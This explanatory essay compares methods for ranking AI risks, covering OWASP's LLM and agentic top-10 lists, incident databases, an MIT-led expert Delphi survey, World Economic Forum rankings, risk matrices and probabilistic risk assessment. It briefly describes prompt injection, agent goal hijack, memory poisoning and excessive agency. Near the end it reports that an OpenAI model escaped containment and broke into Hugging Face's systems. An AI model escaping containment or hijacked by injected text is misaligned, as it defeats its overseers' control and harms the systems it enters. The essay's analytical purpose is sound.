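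Testing the defence explanation requires data on attempted injections as well as successful ones. If well-defended companies recorded 50 successful injections in 100,000 attempts, and poorly defended ones recorded 2,000 in 100,000 similar attempts, the defences would be working. Companies have this data in their logs, at least for the attacks they detect, but few would want to share it.

Auditors could measure under-reporting by looking for successful prompt injections in a sample of companies' systems and checking how many had appeared in a public database. They would need to do the same for other risks. If 5% of both injections and leaks became public, the totals would be far too low but their order would be right. But if 50% of leaks became public and only 5% of injections did, injections could rank below leaks just because a smaller share of them was reported.

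Even if OWASP is right about defences, prompt injection's proper rank depends on the decision a reader faces, so a single ranking can't serve every reader well. A company thinking of cutting its defences needs to know how dangerous prompt injection would be without them. A company that already has good defences and is deciding how to spend another $100,000 needs to know how much danger remains, and might do better to spend the money on checking its model's answers.

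### Why misinformation ranks higher on incidents than in the vote

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, but it ranked near the top by recorded incidents. Respan calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation ended up seventh because the vote had three times the weight of the incidents.

OWASP thinks voters underestimated misinformation. In older chatbots, a wrong answer appeared on a screen where a person could ignore it. Companies now connect models to other software, so a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong action. Mend.io adds that security workers are used to looking for attackers, while misinformation can occur without one. They may also consider wrong answers a quality problem for another team.

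The voters could still be right to rank it low, because a count of incidents doesn't measure how much each one costs. Respan describes the comparison as one of raw incident counts, in which a wrong answer that wastes an afternoon has the same weight as the theft of a million customer records. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a software flaw that an assistant made up. If the engineer's time costs $100 an hour, 500 such incidents would cost $150,000, far less than one data breach costing $5 million.

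Mend.io says the incident record shows that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents can't support that claim, which requires data on the loss from each one.

The sources of the incidents may also over-represent misinformation. Anyone who uses a public chatbot can see a wrong answer and post a screenshot, but an injection inside a company's systems is usually visible only to the company and the attacker. The category's name could inflate the count further. OWASP's entry covers models' mistakes, but a classifier might also include cases in which people deliberately used AI to create false pictures or stories. Relabelling a sample would show how common those cases were.

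### The separate list for AI agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the older list covers a model that serves as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, keeps a memory between sessions and acts on other systems. A chatbot that answers questions from a company's manuals belongs mainly under the older list, while an assistant that reads invoices and pays them belongs under both.

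The first entry on the agentic list is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. Tool misuse is second, and identity and privilege abuse is third. Memory and context poisoning (ASI06 on OWASP's site) is sixth. In this attack, someone plants false or harmful text in the agent's memory, so that it affects later sessions too.

The order of the agentic list seems to rest on expert judgement. An anonymous reference page about OWASP credits the list to more than 100 experts and mentions no weighted incident count. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the August 2026 list was the first for which the project had enough data to influence its decisions. If the agentic list does rest on judgement alone, readers have no incident count to compare with the experts' order, and a gap like the one for misinformation could go unnoticed.

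The lists overlap, so incident counts for either one depend on where OWASP draws the boundary. For example, if an agent reads a malicious web page and then deletes a company's files, the incident could count as prompt injection or excessive agency on the older list, and as goal hijack or tool misuse on the agentic list. According to Respan, OWASP advises people to read both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary. That is good advice for securing a system, but it doesn't settle where to count the incident. If OWASP had counted all such incidents only under the agentic list, excessive agency would probably have ranked lower than third in 2026.

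Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its high place. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs freedom to act if it is to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it could leave a company less secure. This is mostly an objection to the usual remedy, since agents with too many permissions could be causing a great deal of harm even if taking permissions away were the wrong response.

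### What general incident collections can count

General collections include many harms besides security failures, such as discrimination and fraud. Two of the largest are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by type of risk, cause and severity.

Collections of recorded incidents can show that a harm has happened, how it happened, and which kinds of harm people are reporting more often. They can't show how often AI use leads to harm, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without an incident. If reported incidents double while use of AI triples, the number of incidents per use has fallen by a third, but a chart of reported incidents will still show a steep rise. The number of reports also depends on how much attention journalists pay to AI.

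Totals from different collections are hard to compare because each has its own definition of an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, according to its website, which is close to the size of OWASP's collection. They include real attacks, but also newly disclosed flaws that attackers may never have used, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and findings from security tests. There is an entry for each type of test in garak, a program that checks language models for weaknesses. Counting the successful attacks would mean removing thousands of entries or checking them one by one. The dataset also leaves out cases of bias unless they involve a security failure, so it has almost nothing for someone studying discrimination.

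Collections also need a way to identify multiple reports of the same event. This dataset merges entries with the same vulnerability number or web link, or with similar titles within a year of each other. When the reports disagree about severity, it keeps the highest rating, so incidents with several reports will tend to look worse than incidents with only one.

Severity is difficult to judge from an incident report, even for people who read it closely. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, rating the severity of ten types of harm in each. MIT measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity, which counts as only "fair", and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act,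 which counts as "moderate". MIT lists incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience as likely reasons for the disagreement.

MIT then compared eight language models with the answers that the reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity, several models matched those answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but human agreement was only 0.31, which was easy to reach. On the AI Act levels, four models did worse than chance. After MIT rewrote its instructions, the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level on all five classifications. But MIT developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents that it used for the final test, so the result may not hold for other incidents. With only ten incidents, changing one answer also moves some scores by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study that will set some incidents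 aside for testing.

The tracker also has to assign each incident a single type of risk, so it can misplace a harm with several causes, as OWASP's classifiers can. MIT suggests instead scoring how relevant every category is to an incident, so that an injection that caused a leak could count towards both categories.

A harm that has never happened has a count of zero in every collection, however well incidents are classified. In the simple formula above, with OWASP's weight for incidents, such a risk can score at most 7.5 out of 10, even if every voter gives it the maximum. If incidents made up half of the total weight, it could score at most 5.

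## Ranking by experts' estimates of probability and severity

Anyone who wants to rank disasters that have never happened has to rely on people's judgement, as the MIT-led survey of AI experts did.

### How the experts made their estimates

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw charts of the whole panel's answers and read other people's reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. This method lets someone who misread a definition correct the mistake, and because answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague. To save time, the team pre-filled the later questionnaires with each expert's earlier answers, which may have discouraged people from changing them.

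To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk. Experts chose the areas they knew about and rated severity only in those. Saeri and colleagues report that the number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Experts divided their 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, publishes the definitions of these levels. The table gives three of the ten areas of harm.

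| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
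| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts used the highest level that applied. An AI failure that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

The team then calculated a mean severity for each risk by multiplying each level's number by its probability, p, and adding the results:

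mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), its mean severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25, or 2.55.

Experts divided their points twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have swayed the experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, one expert may have imagined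 much stronger policies than another.

### The top five and the gaps between them

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The second column gives the number of experts who claimed knowledge of the area.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
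| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Readers can learn very little from the order by mean severity, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. If four of the 71 experts on false information had rated it one level higher, it would have tied with the top three.

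The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but all five intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. Each interval shows roughly how far the average might have moved if the team had recruited a different group of similar experts, so a chance of about 17.5% would be consistent with the answers for any one of these risks.

Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives dangerous capabilities a lead of 8.7 percentage points over false information, with a margin of error of about 6.6, so experts probably do see dangerous capabilities as more likely to end in catastrophe. The lead over competitive dynamics is 4.9 points with a margin of about 6.7, and the lead over weapons and cyberattacks is half a point with a margin of nearly 8. Neither of those leads means much. (The calculation treats the groups of raters as separate,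 although some experts rated several risks.)

The intervals measure only how well the panel's average represents experts of this kind. They would look the same if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

The experts also disagreed much more than the averages show. If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, the width of the interval implies that their estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 27 percentage points. Estimates can't go below zero, so a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% means that a minority gave very high figures and pulled the average up. For example, the average would be 21.5% if three-quarters of the experts said 8% and the other quarter said 62%. Ranking the risks by the median estimate would reduce the effect of those high figures and might change the order.

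Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is. For example, some experts thought the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals was implausible with current designs, while others thought it was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

### Several rankings from one panel

Ranking risks by mean severity can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean severity of 3, the same as a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, but most people would worry much more about the second.

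The scale makes this problem worse because each level covers losses about a hundred or more times as large as those in the level below, while mean severity counts every step as one point. Suppose a substantial harm typically costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion. A risk that is certain to be severe scores 4 and has an expected loss of $1 billion. A risk with an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe scores 3.4, but its expected loss is just over $200 billion.

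The clearest real case is false information, which ranks fifth by mean severity but eighth at best by chance of catastrophe. The other four risks in the table have a higher chance, as do governance failure, at 14%, and AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals, at about 17%. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts environmental harm at 17% too. The marketing news site is not fully reliable on the survey, since it says the experts were most concerned about fraud when they were most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks. But its figure for environmental harm is plausible, because Saeri and colleagues put the chance at 12% even with mitigations.

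Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) confuses the two rankings. It lists the top five risks by mean severity but says they stood out for their higher probabilities of catastrophe. If they were ranked by probability of catastrophe, environmental harm or misalignment would replace false information in the top five. The article also opens with a one-in-five chance of an outcome "that could kill millions", but the experts' figure includes catastrophes that kill nobody.

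The order changes again in the second scenario, which assumes pragmatic mitigations. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, but experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm and inequality replaced competitive dynamics and false information among those five. The size of each fall may partly reflect how tractable experts think the risk is.

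The experts' vote on their top three concerns gives one more order, and the next table compares the results.

| Risk | Place by mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Place among top concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 21.5% | 12% | Joint 4th |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | 16.6% | 7% | Below 5th |
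| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 21.0% | 12% | 1st |
| Power centralization | 4th | 18.0% | 11% | 2nd |
| False information | 5th | 12.8% | 7% | Below 5th |
| Environmental harm | Below 5th | 17% | 12% | Below 5th |

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. This was the largest gap among the risks for which Saeri and colleagues report both rankings. They suggest two possible reasons. Only experts on overreliance rated its severity, while the whole panel voted on top concerns, and people outside a field may judge by what they see in the news. Experts may also care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

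Experts may also use different criteria to answer the two questions. Someone can be most concerned about a moderate harm that is already happening to many people. One expert chose unequal performance across groups, loss of consensus reality and fraud for this reason, explaining that they "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". That expert gave likelihood more weight than severity, which the question allowed.

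The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* lets visitors sort the results in several of these ways. It also offers the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm, which would suit readers who want to prevent common harms as well as rare disasters. Anyone who quotes the survey's "top risk" should therefore say which measure they mean.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

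The experts seem to expect surprisingly many catastrophes. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They didn't ask experts for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and the risks are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, so experts may have counted the same disaster twice. The true combined figure could be much closer to the largest single estimate than to 85%.

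The definition of catastrophe also makes high probability estimates more likely. A risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one of ten areas, including privacy and toxic content. If a risk had an independent 1% chance of reaching that level in each area, its chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. An expert could therefore give a high estimate while thinking a million deaths very unlikely.

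The scale may also give the same score to catastrophes that are not equally bad. Saeri and colleagues give the example of "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove. It scores the same as one million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer to 100 million. If so, power centralization should rank higher than fourth, because its worst outcome gets the same 5 points as a much smaller disaster.

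During testing, the team raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between the top two levels, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither. Experts also had to decide how to treat losses that build up over time. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with practical measures. A loss of $20 billion in one year falls in the gap, but five years of such losses total $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

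The lower end of the scale is too sensitive for harms that affect a whole economy. PPC Land quotes an expert who imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, losing a year's work to AI. Their combined loss of $10 million would be enough to reach the middle level. Almost any risk that affects millions of people will pass that level, so the scores for global risks bunch together in the upper half of the scale, which is probably one reason the top five are so close.

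Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the realistic alternative were an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance wouldn't cover, the formula might not have made them worse off. The severity is lower if experts count only the deaths that the alternative would have prevented, rather than every death linked to the formula. Experts who counted differently would disagree about severity even if they expected the same events.

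Saeri and colleagues argue that comparing 24 different risks requires a common scale. They adapted theirs from two existing frameworks and tested it with six experts, who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. They accept that small changes in the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%, and they describe that figure as a reference point for comparison. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. That would help most with comparing deaths and political harms, which depends on people's values as well as on facts.

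### Whether the panel was unusually worried

People who agree to spend hours on a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. The team could track responses for two of its four recruitment channels, and 163 of the 826 people invited through those channels (about 20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Of the experts who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America.

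Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects. They chose specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack.

The ranking could be distorted because different people rated different risks. If experts on dangerous capabilities tend to give high figures for everything, while experts on toxic content tend to give low ones, dangerous capabilities would rank higher even if a single group rating both risks would have put them level. This is a greater danger to the ranking than a panel whose members are all equally prone to worry, which would make every estimate too high but might leave the order right.

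A researcher could test this with the published data by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both. The vote on top concerns provides a partial check, because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. Power centralization, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks are in the top five by both mean severity and votes. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five only by mean severity, so their high rank may depend more on who rated them or how the scale works.

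### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

Forecasting tournaments ask people to estimate the probability of future events, and some also have them argue with one another and update their estimates. Participants often include superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that two tournaments produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the top of that range.

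Part of the gap comes from how a disaster was defined. One of the tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while the MIT-led survey required one million, or a large enough harm of another kind. How much this explains depends on how much rarer larger disasters are. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster three times as rare, one that kills 800 million is about 24 times as rare as one that kills a million. The panel's 21.5% would then correspond to about 0.9%, still well above the tournaments' range. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster five times as rare, the figure falls to about 0.2%, inside the range. Nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions for AI. Both calculations also overstate the panel's estimate for mass death, because the 21.5% includes other kinds of harm.

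The ranking also depends on who gives the estimates. Saeri and colleagues point out that in long-range forecasting, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that have been settled, but those questions were mostly about more ordinary events over shorter periods. Specialists may know of dangers that others miss, or they may think about disaster so often in their work that it starts to seem likely.

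Saeri and colleagues answer that the panel's figures are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This comparison is weak support for the exact figures. If the panel's estimates were ten times too high, 21.5% would become about 2%, and all 24 risks would fall below the 10% line. The Metaculus question also sets its death threshold at a thousandth of the panel's, so it should have a higher probability than the panel's catastrophe unless its larger financial threshold matters more.

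Saeri and colleagues use the experts' estimates to argue for action as well as to rank risks. They say that many rules for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument depends on the probabilities being roughly right, but the ranking could stay the same even if all of them were ten times too high.

The estimates are also out of date. The panel finished in November 2025, about eight months before an OpenAI model escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in July 2026. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey as AI improves. Asking the same people again would show whether incidents like this one change their minds, because differences in the results couldn't come from a change in who answered.

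### How the time horizon moves AI up and down

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks AI against other dangers, such as war, inflation and extreme weather. It draws on survey answers from 1,302 people in business, government, universities and other organisations. The survey ran in August and September 2025, when the MIT-led panel was also starting work. Respondents considered 33 global risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", over three time periods.

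| Period | What people were asked for | AI | Misinformation | Cyber insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The one risk most likely to cause a global crisis | 8th | 5th | 9th |
| Next two years | A severity score from 1 to 7 for each risk | 30th | 2nd | 6th |
| Next ten years | A severity score from 1 to 7 for each risk | 5th | 4th | 8th |

AI ranks 22 places lower over two years than over one, which makes little sense as a forecast and is probably due to a change in the question. For the one-year ranking, respondents each chose a single top risk for 2026. Only 4% of them, or about 52 people, chose AI, but that was enough for eighth place because the votes were spread over so many risks. The two-year ranking used average severity scores, which favor risks that most respondents take seriously. Those 52 people could do little to raise AI's average among the 1,105 who scored severity.

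The two-year and ten-year rankings use the same question, so comparing them better shows how the time horizon affects a risk's rank. AI ranks 25 places higher in the ten-year ranking, and the World Economic Forum reports that AI's severity score also has one of the largest increases. AI therefore didn't rise only because the scores of other risks fell.

The Forum suggests that AI may rank low on the two-year list because people see its dangers as distant, or because they count them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation fits the list's categories, since someone worried about AI-generated propaganda could give misinformation a high score and AI a low one. But misinformation and armed conflict are also on the ten-year list, so overlap alone would keep AI low there too. A belief that AI will become more dangerous with time better explains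 why it ranks higher on the ten-year list.

The World Economic Forum asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk but not separately for its probability, so it is somewhat unclear what the scores measure. One person might score how bad an AI disaster would be if it happened, while another might give a lower score because a disaster within two years seemed unlikely. Respondents to the MIT-led survey instead estimated the probability of each level of harm, which avoids this ambiguity.

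However, the MIT-led survey covers only one five-year period, which falls between the Forum's two horizons. AI ranks near the bottom of the Forum's list at one horizon and near the top at the other. Asking the same experts about 2035 as well would show which of the 24 risks they expect to grow, and whether they expect slow harms such as unemployment and loss of human agency to overtake cyberattacks.

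## Turning estimates into an order: likelihood, severity, tractability and permanence

Ranking risks by estimates of probability and severity requires a rule for combining them, and different rules can put different risks first. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), the researcher Sella Nevo names cyberattacks as the most imminent risk, "even if it's not the worst-case scenario". On that view, cyberattacks would come first in a list ordered by likelihood but not in one ordered by severity.

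### Five rules applied to four invented risks

Suppose a government has these estimates for the next five years. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Share of expected loss a fixed budget would prevent | Could society recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data leaks | 0.9 | $2 billion | 60% | Yes |
| B. Wrong outputs that people act on | 0.5 | $8 billion | 40% | Yes |
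| C. A pathogen made with AI's help | 0.01 | $2,000 billion | 5% | Yes |
| D. Lasting loss of human control over AI | 0.005 | $1,000 billion | 1% | No |

The last column is about society as a whole. The example assumes that society could eventually recover from anything except D, even though some harm to individuals would be permanent.

If p is the probability, L the loss, f the share that the budget would prevent and c the size of the budget, five common rules give these results:

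| Rule | Rank by | Results for A, B, C and D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | p | 0.9, 0.5, 0.01, 0.005 | A, B, C, D |
| Severity | L | $2bn, $8bn, $2,000bn, $1,000bn | C, D, B, A |
| Expected loss | p × L | $1.8bn, $4bn, $20bn, $5bn | C, D, B, A |
| Tractability | (p × L × f) / c | $1.08bn, $1.6bn, $1bn, $0.05bn per budget | B, A, C, D |
| Permanence | Irreversible harms first, then p × L | Only D is irreversible | D, C, B, A |

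Ranking by likelihood alone makes sense when the losses are of similar size. Here the losses differ in size, and ranking by likelihood would still put A first if a leak cost only $2.

Ranking by the worst case needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them. But the result depends on how bad a case people are willing to imagine. If someone argued that a leak of military secrets could start a war, A's worst case might become worse than C's, even if the story were far-fetched.

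Expected loss combines both estimates. It suits an organisation with many separate risks, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. An insurer with a million car policies, for example, can rely on the average. A society faces C only once in the five years, and it will lose either nothing or $2 trillion, not the average of $20 billion. The average can still guide priorities, but it doesn't show how large the loss could be.

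Tractability is how much the next budget would achieve. A budget of $100 million would prevent $16 of expected loss per dollar if spent on B, $10.80 on A, $10 on C and 50 cents on D. The standard advice is to spend in proportion to expected loss, which would put about 65% of the money into C and only 13% into B. If the loss prevented for each risk is proportional to the money spent on it, that split would prevent about $0.93 billion, while spending everything on B would prevent $1.6 billion.

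A tractability ranking also changes as people act on it. After the first budget, B's expected loss falls to $2.4 billion. A second budget spent on B that prevented 40% of the remainder would save $0.96 billion, less than the same money would save on A or C. The second budget should therefore go to A and the third to C.

### How wrong an estimate can be before the order changes

Sensitivity testing means changing the estimates to see when the ranking changes. C ranks first by expected loss as long as its probability times $2,000 billion is more than D's $5 billion, so it loses first place if its probability is below 0.0025. The original estimate of 0.01 could be nearly four times too high without changing C's place. That margin is small for a danger with no loss history, because careful experts can differ by a factor of ten or more on such estimates.

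| Rule | First | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A | A's probability falls below 0.5 |
| Severity | C | C's loss falls below $1,000 billion |
| Expected loss | C | C's probability falls below 0.0025, or D's rises above 0.02 |
| Tractability | B | C's probability rises above 0.016, or the budget prevents less than 27% of B |
| Permanence | D | Evidence that society could recover from D |

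B's lead in tractability is the least secure, because C would overtake it if the probability of a pathogen were 1.6% instead of 1%. Smaller errors can together have the same effect. If the probability were 1.3% and the preventable share 6.5%, C would save $1.69 billion and move into first place, though neither change alone would be enough. People who test one estimate at a time may therefore think a ranking is more secure than it is.

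The true values can also change after publication. Nevo told RAND that its evaluations show AI models getting closer to being able to synthesise pathogens on their own, so an estimate for a risk like C could be too low within a year.

The expected loss also depends on how a list maker averages experts' answers. If half of the experts put the probability of C at 0.1% and the other half at 10%, the ordinary average is 5.05%, and the expected loss is $101 billion. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 1%, and the expected loss is back to $20 billion. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be correct.

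### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Instead of exact numbers, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with levels of probability on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or rating, such as green for low priority and red for high. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes this as the typical way companies assess AI risks, and says that the scores rest mainly on intuition and each team's reading of its own case.

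A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when the estimates are right. Suppose a company calls a probability high if it is at least 10%, and a loss high if it is at least $100 million. It rates a risk low if both are low, and medium if only one is high. A chatbot error with a 9% chance of costing $90 million has an expected loss of $8.1 million and a low rating. The theft of a model, with a 1% chance of costing $110 million, has an expected loss of $1.1 million and a medium rating. The company would deal with the theft first, even though its expected loss is about one-seventh that of the chatbot error.

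Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, applies a matrix from a US military standard to two example fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent enough for the top frequency level, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

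*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proved that moving the boundaries won't remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof in plain terms. All risks with the same expected loss, k, lie on the curve p = k / L, where p is the probability and L is the loss. The curve slopes downwards because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to keep k the same. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge runs from one cell into the other. If the two cells have different ratings, some points just above the curve in the lower-rated cell have a higher expected loss than some points just below it in the higher-rated cell. Every matrix with more than one rating has such an edge.

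Cox then argued that, at a minimum, every red risk in a matrix should be larger than every green one. This means a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell, so the matrix needs at least three colours. Cox also required that a small rise in probability and loss not move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as possible. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

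That colouring helps little in ranking the four invented risks. If probability runs from 0 to 1 and loss from zero to $2,000 billion, each divided into equal thirds, A and B fall in the left column and C and D in the bottom row. All four are green, although C's expected loss is 11 times A's. Cox calls this range compression, and found that typical matrices can correctly and clearly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

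Matrices do worst when severe harms are also rare, as many AI risks are thought to be. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, that each counts as high above 0.5, and that probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.6 then has a probability of 0.15, so the product is 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A risk with severity 0.4 has a probability of 0.35, so the product is 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium risk on this line has a product below 0.125, and every low one has a product of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore orders every such pair wrongly, while ordering them at random would get half right on average.

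Real cases may be less extreme. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used Canadian data to place 12 infections spread by blood transfusion on a matrix. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, yet every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every one rated low. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented infections that followed the same general pattern. Range compression was a problem even in the real data, since the largest low-rated risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

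### Why multiplying scores misleads

Some teams number the levels of likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. These numbers form an ordinal scale, which fixes only the order of the levels, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper points out that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale.

Of the four invented risks, A and B are severe (4) and C and D are catastrophic (5) on the severity scale from the MIT-led survey. Suppose probability scores 5 above 70%, 4 from 40% to 70%, and 1 below 2%. Multiplying the two scores gives 20 for A, 16 for B and 5 for both C and D. Apart from the tie between C and D, this reverses the order by expected loss, because a five-point scale can't show that C's loss is 1,000 times A's.

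The order can also depend on how the levels are numbered. With levels numbered 1 to 5, a catastrophe with the lowest probability scores 1 × 5 = 5, less than a moderate harm one level more likely, which scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the same expert judgements give the catastrophe a score of 16 and the moderate harm a score of 8.

Engineers have long used this kind of multiplication. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weaknesses in products, they multiply a severity score by other scores, including one for how easily someone can detect the failure. Krisper objects that easy detection can greatly reduce the final number without reducing the hazard.

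Murphy and Matthews propose replacing intuitive scores with 64 observable factors, such as whether a company has tested a system for bias and how many users its errors would affect. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a test took place than on whether bias should score a 4. But the method then adds the factors' scores, and addition isn't defined on an ordinal scale. The inputs can be more reliable, but the total still doesn't measure expected loss.

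### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of the events that would have to happen before a harm occurs, instead of using scores. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and engineers use it at nuclear plants to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a version for AI, with a workbook that guides assessors through it.

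In the invented example, an assessor might divide C into four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

1. A group seriously tries to make a pathogen: 0.5.
2. An AI system gives it decisive help: 0.2.
3. The group makes and releases the pathogen: 0.2.
4. The outbreak becomes a catastrophe: 0.5.

The product is 0.01, the original estimate for C. If two of the steps are only half as likely as the assessor thought, the product falls to 0.0025 and C ties with D for first place by expected loss. If all four are half as likely, it falls to about 0.0006, and C drops to last. Readers can see from the chain which assumption to argue about, which they can't see from a single figure of 1%. They can also see where a safeguard would help. For example, one that halved the likelihood of the second step would halve the whole risk.

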